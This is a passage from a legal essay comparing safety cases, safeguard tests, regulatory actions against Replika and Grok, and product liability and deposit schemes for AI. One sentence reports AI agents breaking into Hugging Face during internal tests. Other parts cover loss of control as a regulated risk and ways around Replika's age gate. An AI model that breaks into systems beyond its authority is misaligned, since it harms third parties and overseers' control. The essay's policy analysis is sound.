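Wasil and colleagues make the strongest case for putting the burden on developers, who under their "affirmative safety" approach must show that they keep risks below limits set by a regulator. American manufacturers of infant cribs and nuclear reactors already have to produce evidence of this kind. Reactor manufacturers, for example, must show that a reactor's core would be damaged less than once in 10,000 years. For AI, Wasil and colleagues suggest, as illustrations, limiting the chance of a major threat from biological weapons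 to 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a widespread increase in discrimination to 1 in 10,000.

In German law, reversing the burden of proof in this way needs a statute that allows precaution, like the one for nuclear power. Without such a statute, Lower Saxony could not have saved its dog ordinance by requiring owners to prove that their breeds were harmless. A middle way, which fits a test of safeguards well, is for each side to prove what it is better placed to know. The state shows that a type of model is abstractly dangerous without safeguards, which it can do by testing, and the provider then has to show that its own safeguards are good enough.

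A model's capability should matter under both methods, because a filter that fails to block some requests does no harm if the model can provide less information about pathogens than a school textbook.

A safety case has the advantage of making the provider search for failures that nobody has thought of, though the provider may not search hard. The case can also include a margin for failures the provider misses. This reflects the uncertainty better than a clean test result with no margin, but the size of the margin is also a guess.

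A court can review a test result much as it reviews a speeding fine, by asking whether the equipment worked, whether the officer followed the procedure and whether the number was over the limit. A safety case is harder to review. In the pathogen example, "expert assessment" is the evidence that the test requests resemble real ones and that the harm estimates are cautious enough. German judges could ask whether the authority had prepared its forecast diligently and considered the objections, but they could not recalculate the forecast.

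For a possible catastrophe, though, a safety case may be more useful to the judges. The CERN decision depended on the quality of the reasons for and against, and the court would have learned little about those from a list of filter results.

### What the EU Code of Practice already requires

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires most of the parts of a safety case under other names. Independent experts drafted the chapter to help providers of models with systemic risk comply with the AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

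A provider that signs has to examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, it defines measurable levels of risk based on what the model can do and explains which levels are acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case evaluators underestimated the model or users get past the safeguards. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

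The provider explains this decision in a Model Report to the AI Office. The report must give a detailed justification and list the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. These conditions are similar to the defeaters in an engineer's safety case. If one of them occurs, the provider must update the report. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report every six months even if none occurs.

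The Code also sensibly requires that the more a provider's justification depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the provider tests it, including against people who try to defeat it. Independent evaluators must take part unless the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed as safe or the provider has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

The Code differs from the approach that Wasil and colleagues want in three ways. The provider chooses the acceptable level of risk itself. It can express its risk estimate in words, such as "moderate", without calculating anything. It can also release the model without waiting for approval, since the AI Office normally receives the report by the day of release. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

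Much therefore depends on how critically the AI Office reads these reports. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter. If the computing threshold brings in many more, the same staff will have less time for each report.

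### What developers have published

Anthropic's earlier safety policy resembled a test of safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the policy set levels of capability and the protections each level required. The company promised to pause if it reached a level without having the required protections in place. In May 2025 it activated the third level of protection for a new model.

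In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and began publishing Risk Reports. The first assesses how far Anthropic's systems pose catastrophic risks, given both their capabilities and their safeguards. A safety case answers the same question, but for one model in one setting rather than several systems at once. The drawback of the change is that an overall judgement leaves the company more room to persuade itself that the risks are acceptable, whereas outsiders could check fairly easily whether a required protection was in place.

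Outside review can reduce that problem. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has a chapter on how such reviews work.

Most other publications contain only parts of a safety case. Developers release system cards, which describe a new model's dangers, test results and safeguards. Feakins and colleagues see implicit risk assessments in these cards and want developers to connect the parts, with a log of every hazard and of who accepted the remaining risk. The full safety cases, including the one by Clymer and colleagues, mostly concern hypothetical systems.

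### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its original manufacturers had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, published his findings in 2009. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books. Everyone involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that nobody at the aircraft's home base had helped write the document and few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40 per cent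 of the risks were still open, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

He found similar faults in other military safety cases. They were long and obscure, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Above all, the people writing them tried to show that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for ways it might not be. Auditors checked whether the paperwork followed the procedure but didn't judge the quality of the argument. Engineers call the result "paper safety".

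The Nimrod's safety case failed badly, but the inquiry concluded that a careful one would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, still considers safety cases invaluable. He wanted them to be short, easy to read and written with the people who use the equipment, and he wanted the regulator and the armed services to write them instead of the manufacturers. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. The Ministry of Defence later rejected risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues.

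The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt raises a related worry that writing a safety case distorts how developers think. He thinks they would do better to collect evidence. The worry is serious, because a company that has spent billions on a model wants to release it. But someone still has to use the evidence to make a decision, and if nobody writes down the reasoning, outsiders can't criticise it.

### Do tests of safeguards have the same faults?

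A test leaves less room for wishful thinking than a safety case does. If a regulator sets the limit beforehand and the filter fails to meet it, the provider can't explain the failure away by writing more. But a provider that chooses its own test prompts can pick easy ones. Passing tests also breeds complacency, just as thirty years of flying without a fatal fire of this kind did.

Tests encourage box-ticking at least as much as safety cases do. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules with broad principles. Rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to meet only the wording. For example, a provider could train its filter on the kinds of prompts in the official test and leave it weak against everything else. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos argues that the Code is harder to game because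 each measure serves a top-level duty to keep risks acceptable. A provider that tuned its filter to the test would still violate that duty.

Schuett and colleagues propose that regulators begin with principles and close supervision, then add specific rules as they learn what works. This is the right order for dangers as new as AI-assisted pathogens. Regulators can introduce specific tests for medical chatbots sooner, because the chatbots' failures are common enough to count and a pharmacist can recognise a wrong dose.

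Tests of safeguards can also fail to reveal that one is missing. The part of the Nimrod where the fire broke out had no automatic fire suppression system. Inspectors could have tested every such system on the aircraft and found them all in working order. To notice that one was missing, somebody had to ask where a fire might start, and a safety case is meant to address that kind of question.

A regulator could get more honest answers to that question by paying a second team to argue that the model is unsafe. Haddon-Cave, following the safety engineer Tim Kelly, warned that organisations often have people who can write a safety case but nobody skilled enough to challenge it. His own remedy was for the regulator to write the case, which would be difficult for AI because developers know far more about their models than a regulator does. The second team would need less knowledge than the people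 who wrote the case, since it has to find only one serious flaw in the argument.

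## Have regulators judged real chatbots by their outputs or by their safeguards?

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, stopped the companion chatbot Replika from operating there. The Garante had no safety case and had not measured how often the chatbot gave harmful answers. It used such answers as evidence, but the violations it eventually found were missing safeguards and poor information for users. In January 2026 British and EU regulators began investigating sexualised images that people had made with the chatbot Grok. Neither investigation has yet led to findings about Grok.

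### Replika's missing age check

Luka, a San Francisco company, lets users set up its chatbot Replika as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor, and has promoted it as improving their mood and calming their anxiety. Journalists who tested the app reported that it had no filter for children and gave them entirely unsuitable replies. On 2 February 2023 the Garante's president issued an urgent order, which would lapse unless the full authority confirmed it within about a month.

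The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) reports that officials checked Replika themselves and found that a new user had to give only a name, an email address and a gender. Users who told the chatbot they were under age could carry on, and still received replies that were plainly unsuitable for children. Reviewers in the two main app stores had complained about sexual content. Luka's rules were also inconsistent, because the app stores rated Replika for people over 17, while the terms of service banned only children under 13 and required older minors to get a parent's permission. The Garante also counted the advertising against the company, reasoning that a product meant to affect people's moods could increase the risk to those who were emotionally fragile.

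The president ordered Luka to immediately stop processing the personal data of all users in Italy. A chatbot cannot reply without processing what the user writes, so the order was in effect a ban. Luka blocked access from Italy. In June the Garante suspended the order on six conditions. For example, Luka had to ask for users' age on every registration page and prevent anyone it rejected from immediately entering a different date of birth. It also had to let users report unsuitable replies and plan how it would keep minors out.

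In its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the Garante assessed the service as it was on the day of the urgent order. It found that Luka had not considered in advance what could happen if minors signed up, and had done nothing to prevent it. The privacy policy was available only in English and did not explain which legal basis covered which use of data. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to correct the faults that remained in 2025. It also fined the company €5 million, according to the Garante's press release *AI* (2025).

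Luka wrote in 2023 that its mobile app had kept out under-18s even before the order, which contradicts what the officials found. But Luka did not answer the formal charges in 2024, so the Garante never had to defend its evidence against a reply. A court may still examine that evidence, because a challenge to the decision is pending. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Replika’s chatbot maker faces EUR5 million sanction by Italian DPA*, reported that the Garante had also opened a second inquiry, partly into Luka's measures for reducing risk.

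### What the unsuitable replies proved

The Garante had to fit its concern about children into data protection law. Luka had declared that Replika was only for adults, so it did not need children's data to provide the service. By letting children in, it processed more data than necessary. It also broke its duty under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to build safeguards into the design of the service. The safeguards this duty requires depend on how likely and how severe the risks are.

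On this reasoning, sexual replies to children made the missing age check more serious because they showed what children would encounter if nothing kept them out. The replies were not violations in themselves. The Garante used reports of self-harm in the same way. To support its allegations, it cited documented cases that foreign media had linked to the chatbot, without having to establish that the chatbot had caused any of them.

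The reasoning is indirect, because the main harm of a sexual reply to a twelve-year-old has little to do with how much data a company holds. Poscher's theory that data protection exists to guard other interests explains the case better. Under that theory, the Garante was right to ask how the service might harm children's development and which measures would prevent that harm.

But the Garante also applied the traditional view that Poscher rejects when it faulted Luka for not naming a separate legal basis for each use of data. Luka later corrected this by rewriting its privacy policy, but this did not make children safer. The two parts of the decision therefore show what the law gains by looking at the danger of a system. The older approach still has a practical advantage, because officials could prove the fault in the privacy policy by reading it.

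The Garante dropped the charge about children's consent because Luka did not offer Replika to children. A company that declares its chatbot adults-only therefore avoids the rules on children's consent, but it then has to keep children from using it.

### Sexualised images on X

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could use a short written request to get Grok, a chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real people in photographs. The *New York Times* and a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more in nine days, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

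Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened an investigation a week later. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom is examining whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, took proportionate measures to keep people from encountering it, and had systems to take it down quickly. Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent is a crime in Britain, and since 6 February 2026 so is making one. But X would not breach its own duties merely because a user posted an illegal image. Ofcom would have to show that X's risk assessment, preventive measures or removal system fell short, and the images are evidence on that question.

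The scope of Ofcom's investigation has little to do with how dangerous Grok is. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate how the separate Grok app creates illegal images, because Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers content that users share with one another or find through a search. Ofcom could act on pornography in the app, but only to require age checks. It could therefore examine how a picture spread on X, but not how Grok made the same picture in the app. A regulator that judged the system by its design would start with the image generator. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection authority, is investigating both X and xAI, including whether they had appropriate safeguards against harmful images.

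By October, Ofcom had also found that accounts not verified as adult could, in certain circumstances, access age-gated pornography on X. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed it at once, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content. Ofcom has made no findings on the rest of the case and promised another update before the end of 2026.

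The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January to establish whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission thought these risks "seem to have materialised", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026). The Commission thus treated the images as a sign that the assessment or the safeguards had failed.

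X had first limited the tool to paying subscribers and then announced further changes. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images* quotes an official as saying that the Commission was not convinced. The official had good reason to doubt at least the first measure, because it probably reduced the number of images but still let subscribers use the tool to digitally undress anyone.

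Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act and found that none of them mentioned Grok. One report said that offenders who share child sexual abuse material evade controls, but still rated the spread of this material a low risk. She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough connected to it, and that self-assessment cannot work if platforms choose which services to leave out. The reports are the strongest public evidence against X, because anyone can check them without knowing how the model works. But this is one scholar's reading of them, and the Commission has not published its own.

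She also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had, by an outside estimate, 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. A team that small makes it less plausible that anyone was testing Grok thoroughly or closing gaps as they appeared, though staff numbers don't measure how well a filter works.

Both regulators have since turned to rules for all companies. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes, and the EU's new ban on AI systems that lack adequate safeguards against such images took effect on 2 December. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new provisions when it has not enforced the existing ones. She is right that another law will not speed up an investigation, but the new ban also binds providers of image generators that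 are not connected to a social network, whereas the Digital Services Act applies to Grok through the platform.

### Did anyone measure the safeguards?

For Replika, the Garante did more than note that safeguards were missing, but it did not calculate how well any of them worked. By 2025 Luka had introduced an age gate, and technical staff looked for ways around it:

- Children could register with a false date of birth, enter the real one in their profile afterwards, and keep their access.
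- The 24-hour wait for rejected users did not work in a private browser window, where they could register with another email address.
- The program that was supposed to recognise minors from their messages reacted only if they stated their age unambiguously, and then merely asked them to confirm that they were over 18.

Staff also found a button for reporting unsuitable replies, but could not establish what happened after anyone pressed it.

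These checks suited their purpose. In 2023 officials could see from the registration form that there was no age check. They needed very few tests to find out whether the chatbot blocked children who gave their age. If it had blocked even a quarter of them, ten attempts in a row would all have succeeded only about 6 per cent of the time (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056). The Garante did not publish how many attempts it made. A reproducible way around the gate, such as the private browser window, is also enough to show a fault without statistics.

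To decide whether an age check is good enough, a regulator would need to know not just that it has gaps, but how many children get through and how many adults it wrongly blocks. The Garante never had to measure either, because Luka began with no age check and then introduced one with obvious gaps. But it did reject the idea that companies can wait for a perfect method. In its view, the lack of a common European standard that guaranteed reliable age checks did not excuse having no age check.

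There are no published findings on Grok to compare with this, but a preliminary finding about advertisements gives some idea of how the Commission might reason. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the European Commission objected to how Meta handles scams on Facebook and Instagram. Investigators found that millions of fraudulent advertisements had produced billions of views. The Commission used these numbers to support its view that Meta had not properly assessed how likely and how severe the harm was, or taken effective measures. It did not treat each advertisement as a separate violation.

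The Commission noted that the risk had stayed largely unchanged across four annual reports, and that Meta had not adapted its measures to detect fake accounts that post scams in bulk. It did not say what share of scams Meta would have to stop. The findings are provisional because Meta can still reply, and they came more than two and a half years after the Commission opened the case. At that pace, X would receive preliminary findings about Grok in the second half of 2028.

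Replika and Grok are only two products, both prominent and unusually well documented, so they cannot show how regulators treat chatbots in general. The completed case, against Replika, supports only the narrow conclusion that a regulator can act against a chatbot for its missing safeguards and use its answers as proof, without explaining how the model works. Neither the Garante nor, so far, Ofcom or the Commission has had to decide the harder question of whether a filter that stops 99 in 100 harmful answers is enough.

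### When did Replika become a danger?

Replika is the better case for applying the German doctrine, although Italian officials were not bound by it. The type of system here is a chatbot that produces sexual replies and admits anyone with an email address. By general experience, children try out popular apps, and officials had confirmed that the chatbot still gave unsuitable replies to users who said they were children. Legislators have largely accepted that sexual content harms children. The Online Safety Act, for instance, requires platforms to keep pornography away from children.

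The abstract danger therefore existed as soon as Luka offered this design to the public. The evidence is stronger than in the dog cases, where researchers disputed the link between breed and biting, because a chatbot without an age check clearly lets children use it. The Garante's other concern, for emotionally fragile adults, had much weaker support in February 2023. It rested mainly on press reports and Luka's advertising, which would justify a suspicion at most. The cases of self-harm add little without comparative figures, since the app may attract people who are already in distress.

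A concrete danger clearly existed whenever a particular child was in a conversation that was turning sexual. The Garante wrote of "concreti rischi", or concrete risks, but it identified no such child, so it was not using the phrase in the German sense. One could argue from Wallenfels's point about typical trees that the service as a whole was concretely dangerous too. The argument is stronger here than for the medical chatbot, because a child could get unsuitable replies in ordinary use rather than in one answer out of two hundred. One could say that some child in Italy would get such replies on this app, probably within the week, which covers most of Heißenhuber's questions about who, where, when and how. A strict court might still insist on knowing more about the child.

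Under the GDPR the Garante did not have to settle this, because the duty to build in safeguards applies from the design stage. In principle, it could therefore have lawfully issued an order before February 2023, at any time after Luka began offering Replika in Italy without an age check, provided that officials had first run the same tests. It did not have to wait for press reports or for a child to be injured.

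Whether an earlier order could have been a complete ban is less certain. The Garante restricted adults' data as well because Luka had no way to tell adults from children, which is a good reason for a ban of a few weeks. But after Luka reported on 31 March that it had introduced an age gate, adults had to wait almost twelve more weeks before the Garante suspended the order. The gaps that staff later found in the age gate partly justify this caution. Yet in 2025, when the Garante knew about those gaps, it gave Luka 30 days to close them and did not stop the service again. The most defensible early order would have briefly suspended the service, until Luka had an age check that passed basic tests.

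## What is left for liability and criminal law?

The medical chatbot's filter may satisfy every requirement a regulator sets and still let 500 harmful answers through each day. If one of those answers tells a heart patient to take a third dose and the patient dies, the provider has broken no rule. The regulator can order a correction to protect future users, but any fine goes to the state, so the family can get compensation only through civil liability.

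An AI system that complies with safety rules can still injure people, because the rules reduce risk without removing it. The public has to accept the remaining risk, but that doesn't mean the person harmed should bear the cost. German law has long separated the question of whether a risk is allowed from the question of who pays for the harm. The keeper of a pet dog must pay if it bites someone, even if the keeper was careful and no authority considers the breed dangerous. This is strict liability (*Gefährdungshaftung*, or liability for creating a danger), whereas under ordinary fault liability a careful keeper would owe nothing.

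### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces the old rules for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

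The directive expressly makes software a product. Its recitals explain the provisions but do not bind courts as the provisions do. They count AI systems as software, whether they run on a user's device or in the cloud, and treat their providers as manufacturers (European Union, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024, text before signature). A chatbot released in 2025 can come under the new rules later, because a substantial update counts as a new product. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially, but a business that substantially modifies a free and open-source model and then sells it becomes its manufacturer.

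Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used only for work, and damage to data that is not used for work at all. The directive does not cover discrimination, invasions of privacy or purely financial loss on their own. A job applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software therefore has to rely on equality law.

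It is also uncertain whether the directive covers a chatbot's bad advice. The recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an incorrect health tip, which told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, did not make a newspaper a defective product. A provider could argue that a wrong dose from a chatbot is also only bad information. The better view is that a chatbot differs from a newspaper because its software produces the dose when it runs. Under the recitals, software can cause damage through its execution, and a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and this behaviour causes harm. But no court has yet applied the new directive to such a case.

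### How a family could prove its case

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public may expect. Courts consider its design, its foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning. A warning about mistakes would not be enough to make an otherwise defective chatbot safe. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, courts must also consider any failure to prevent it. This provision could also apply to safety filters that a company sells to chatbot providers.

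Following the safety rules does not protect a provider from liability unless the rules caused the defect. If a provider breaks a rule meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, a court will presume a defect.

The family must in principle prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. An opaque model makes this difficult, so the directive helps them in several ways:

- Once the claim is plausible, the court must order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. This could include test results and the record of the conversation. If the provider refuses, the court presumes a defect.
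- The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle exploding in normal use.
- If the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- If proof remains excessively difficult, for example because of the technology's complexity, the family need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. They do not have to explain how the AI works.

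The provider may rebut each presumption, but the directive still comes close to Poscher's view that the law can work without tracing what happens inside a system. It also gives safeguard tests a second use, as evidence of a defective design, for example when one answer in two hundred recommends a harmful dose. The record of the conversation can then show that this patient received such an answer.

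A provider can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. Testers can find a tendency to get doses wrong, so it would not be enough that nobody could have predicted the particular answer. The defence is more plausible for a failure so rare that no feasible number of tests would reveal it. If the chatbot was defective, a criminal's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the provider owes, although a court may reduce it for the injured person's own fault.

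### Does a potential defect count?

In 2005 an importer of pacemakers made by the American company Boston Scientific warned doctors that a seal might gradually degrade and drain the battery early. It advised them to consider replacing the devices, according to Reuters' *EU court rules Boston Scientific must pay pacemaker replacement surgery* (2015). German health insurers wanted the company to pay for the operations, and the dispute was over whether they had to show that each pacemaker was faulty.

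The Court of Justice of the European Union decided that where products of one series have a potential defect, a court may classify all of them as defective. It reasoned, in passages quoted in Sanchez Graells's *Don't skip a beat*, that patients with implanted medical devices are particularly vulnerable and may expect an especially high level of safety. The manufacturer must also pay to replace a device where this is necessary to restore the expected level of safety, according to the Court's *Where a medical device has a potential defect* (2015). For a group of implanted defibrillators, the importer had recommended only switching off a magnetic switch, and the Court left it to the German court to decide whether that was sufficient.

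This is close to a finding of abstract danger. The Court relied on the probability of harm for the type of device, P(harm | T) in the notation used for Poscher's analysis, and did not require the probability for the individual device, P(harm | T, C). The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had warned that waiting for actual damage "would disregard the preventative function" of EU product safety law (quoted by the law firm Michelmores).

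Presuming a defect from other products in the same series is less necessary for AI models than for pacemakers. Some pacemaker seals would degrade and others would hold, and the insurers could not show which were which. Copies of one version of a model are identical, so a defect in the design would be in every copy, and only the conversations differ. The family can therefore prove the defect by testing the version that the patient used. As with pacemakers, they would still have to prove that the defect caused the death.

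The judgment could help people the defect has not yet injured. If tests showed that the AI in an implanted insulin pump miscalculated doses too often, patients could perhaps recover the cost of an operation to replace it. People who no longer trust a chatbot have no such cost to recover, because they can stop using it.

The reasoning also has limits. The Court based it partly on the devices' abnormal potential for damage, which a chatbot that recommends films does not have. The new directive's recitals give life-sustaining medical devices as an example, and refer to a series in which one product has already proved defective. This seems stricter than the judgment, which required only a potential defect. Every model also fails sometimes, so if any potential failure counted, every chatbot would be defective. A court would therefore have to ask whether a model fails more often than users may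 reasonably expect. Comparisons with similar products could help answer that.

Sanchez Graells fears that manufacturers will pass the cost of such liability on to patients, and that some patients will be unable to afford the device as a result. This is less of a concern for most AI systems, because an update costs far less than surgery.

### False statements and copied images

Product liability does not help someone whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime, because it does not cover damage to reputation. Feng, in *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*, proposes how German tort law could deal with such cases and with copyright infringement. A provider does not write the accusation, so Feng would hold it liable only if it breached a duty of care. German courts impose such duties on people who control a source of danger and can reasonably prevent it from harming others.

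Feng derives the content of these duties from the law on internet platforms. A platform generally has to act once it knows about a specific infringement, usually because the person affected has reported it. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, applied a similar rule to a search engine whose autocomplete suggested defamatory phrases. For a public chatbot, a report from the victim or a trusted organisation would trigger the duty, and the provider would then have to prevent the same infringement from recurring.

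The duty would vary along the supply chain. A company that only supplies a model to other businesses, or releases it as open source, would in principle not have to respond to such reports, since the businesses that build products with the model control how people use it. A service with a particularly high risk of infringement might have to look for it without waiting for reports. Feng cites a Chinese case about a platform on which users could train and share small add-on models. One add-on made the image generator reliably produce Ultraman, a Japanese character. The court expected more care from the platform because the results had become predictable and users could repeat them indefinitely.

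The regional court in Kiel was stricter, holding the operator of an automated business directory liable for false statements about a company even though the operator did not know about them. Feng considers this unreasonable because providers would have to monitor every output. Feng regards compliance with the AI Act as some evidence of sufficient care, but not as conclusive.

The comparison with platforms is weak because a platform stores what someone else wrote, so the victim can often sue the author, whereas a chatbot's false accusation has no other author. The knowledge requirement also conflicts with judging a system as a whole. Under the case law that Feng follows, knowing in general that a service is used for infringements is not enough to make the provider liable. A provider whose own tests showed that one in two hundred answers about real people was defamatory could therefore wait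 for each victim to complain, although a regulator would treat that figure as the most important fact about the system.

Feng's proposal to wait for a report is still sensible for rare mistakes that a provider could not find without help. For frequent mistakes, a court should ask whether the provider took reasonable precautions across the whole system, and should treat the provider as knowing what the test results showed. Feng does not propose waiting in cases of physical injury, such as a fatal dose, where it would make no sense.

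### Could liability replace regulation?

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) argued, before the AI Act was final, that liability should be the main way to regulate AI. It objected that product safety rules start from possible harms and work backwards to preventive measures, which is hard for a technology with so many uses. The proposed act required training data to be "free of errors and complete". Nobody can check this without already knowing the truth the data are supposed to represent, and data that were accurate last year may now be out of date. The act also relied on human supervision, although people are too slow to check every output and would probably miss rare failures.

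Under liability, the state would not have to prescribe how companies prevent harm. A company that expected to pay for a breach would have a reason to know what data it had used and how to retrain the system. Kretschmer and colleagues propose dividing responsibility between developers and the businesses that use their systems, partly according to where the harmful input came from. This approach adds little cost to harmless products, and it could cover risks that legislators had not listed.

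The final act softened the requirement on data, but the wider argument is still persuasive for medical chatbots, whose mistakes can have identifiable victims. It is much weaker for diffuse harms, where each person's loss may be too small to sue over, and for catastrophes, where the company could not pay the damages.

European politicians disagree about whether AI needs its own liability rules. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which would have made it easier to sue over an AI system's output when somebody was at fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. According to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), Socialists and Greens wanted liability rules back in an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament, while the centre-right said that the AI Act was enough. A Green member compared harmful AI to a phone charger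 that explodes, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay.

The comparison suits the chatbot and the heart patient, whose family may soon have much the same claim as the charger's owner. It works less well for the incident that revived the debate, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. The Product Liability Directive compensates only natural persons, so Hugging Face could not use it. The directive also might not cover harm from a company's internal tests of a system it has not yet put on the market or into service in the EU. Supporters of new rules can point to these gaps, while opponents can reply that national tort law already allows negligence claims, though claimants would lack the help with proof that the withdrawn directive offered.

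### A deposit before release

Voeneky and Schmidt (2022) argue in *Fostering the Common Good* that neither advance approval nor liability is sufficient. Companies can evade approval procedures, as Volkswagen's diesel scandal and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes suggest. Liability comes late, and a company can escape much of it by settling or going bankrupt. They therefore propose that companies pay a deposit, which they call regulatory capital, before releasing a high-risk AI product.

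Under the scheme, a law first defines which products are potentially high-risk. For each one, independent experts describe how it might cause damage, estimate the probabilities and set the deposit, taking the company's finances into account. The company also needs a suitable test procedure before it may sell the product. After release, the company collects data on how the product performs, and the experts reassess the deposit regularly, perhaps every year. The deposit compensates anyone the product harms. If it harms nobody, the company gets the money back after perhaps five to ten years.

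Voeneky and Schmidt show mathematically why a company might otherwise take too much risk. In an example with invented figures, a company with €10 million can release a cautious or a risky version of a chatbot, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious accident.

| | Cautious version | Risky version |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if there is no accident | €2 million | €3 million |
| Damage from an accident | €20 million | €500 million |
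| Expected gain for the company, which can lose only €10 million | €1.88 million | €2.87 million |
| Expected gain if all the damage counts | €1.78 million | −€2.03 million |

The company prefers the risky version because it is bankrupt after either accident, so the additional €480 million of damage makes no difference to it. The proposed deposit corrects this:

ρ = (g/c) × P(bankruptcy) × ES.

Here ES is the average loss beyond what the company can pay if it goes bankrupt, g measures how heavily that loss burdens the public, and c measures how much the company values money now. If g and c are equal, the deposit is €0.1 million for the cautious version and €4.9 million for the risky one. Subtracting these amounts from the company's expected gains gives the figures in the last row, so with the deposit the company prefers the cautious version.

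If the experts disagree, the scheme gives more weight to those whose past estimates varied less. For two experts with variances v₁ and v₂, the first expert's weight is v₂/(v₁ + v₂). If the first proposes €2 million, the second proposes €6 million, and the second's variance is three times the first's, the deposit is €3 million.

The deposit is a weaker deterrent than the formula suggests, because the formula counts the whole deposit as a loss, while a company that expects to get it back loses only the use of the money for a few years. Voeneky and Schmidt also hope that the deposits will ensure full compensation, but a deposit based on the average loss cannot do that when the accident is rare and enormous. Here, €4.9 million would cover less than 1 per cent of the damage from the risky version's accident. Each company's deposit pays only for the damage that company causes, which is fair to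 careful companies but means that the fund does not spread the risk.

Start-ups may also struggle to pay the deposit. Voeneky and Schmidt answer that investors can provide the money and will examine the risks more critically if they have to provide it, and that the state can help with products it considers valuable. They prefer a deposit to compulsory insurance partly because insurers lack data on new technologies, but the experts who set the deposit would lack the same data.

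The scheme would work best for products like the medical chatbot, where accidents are frequent enough to estimate and small enough to pay for. A deposit could also be a milder alternative to a ban, which matters when judging whether a ban is proportionate. For a model that might help someone make a pathogen, a deposit could at most supplement strict safeguards, because no company could deposit enough and money would not undo the deaths.

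### Drunk drivers and near misses

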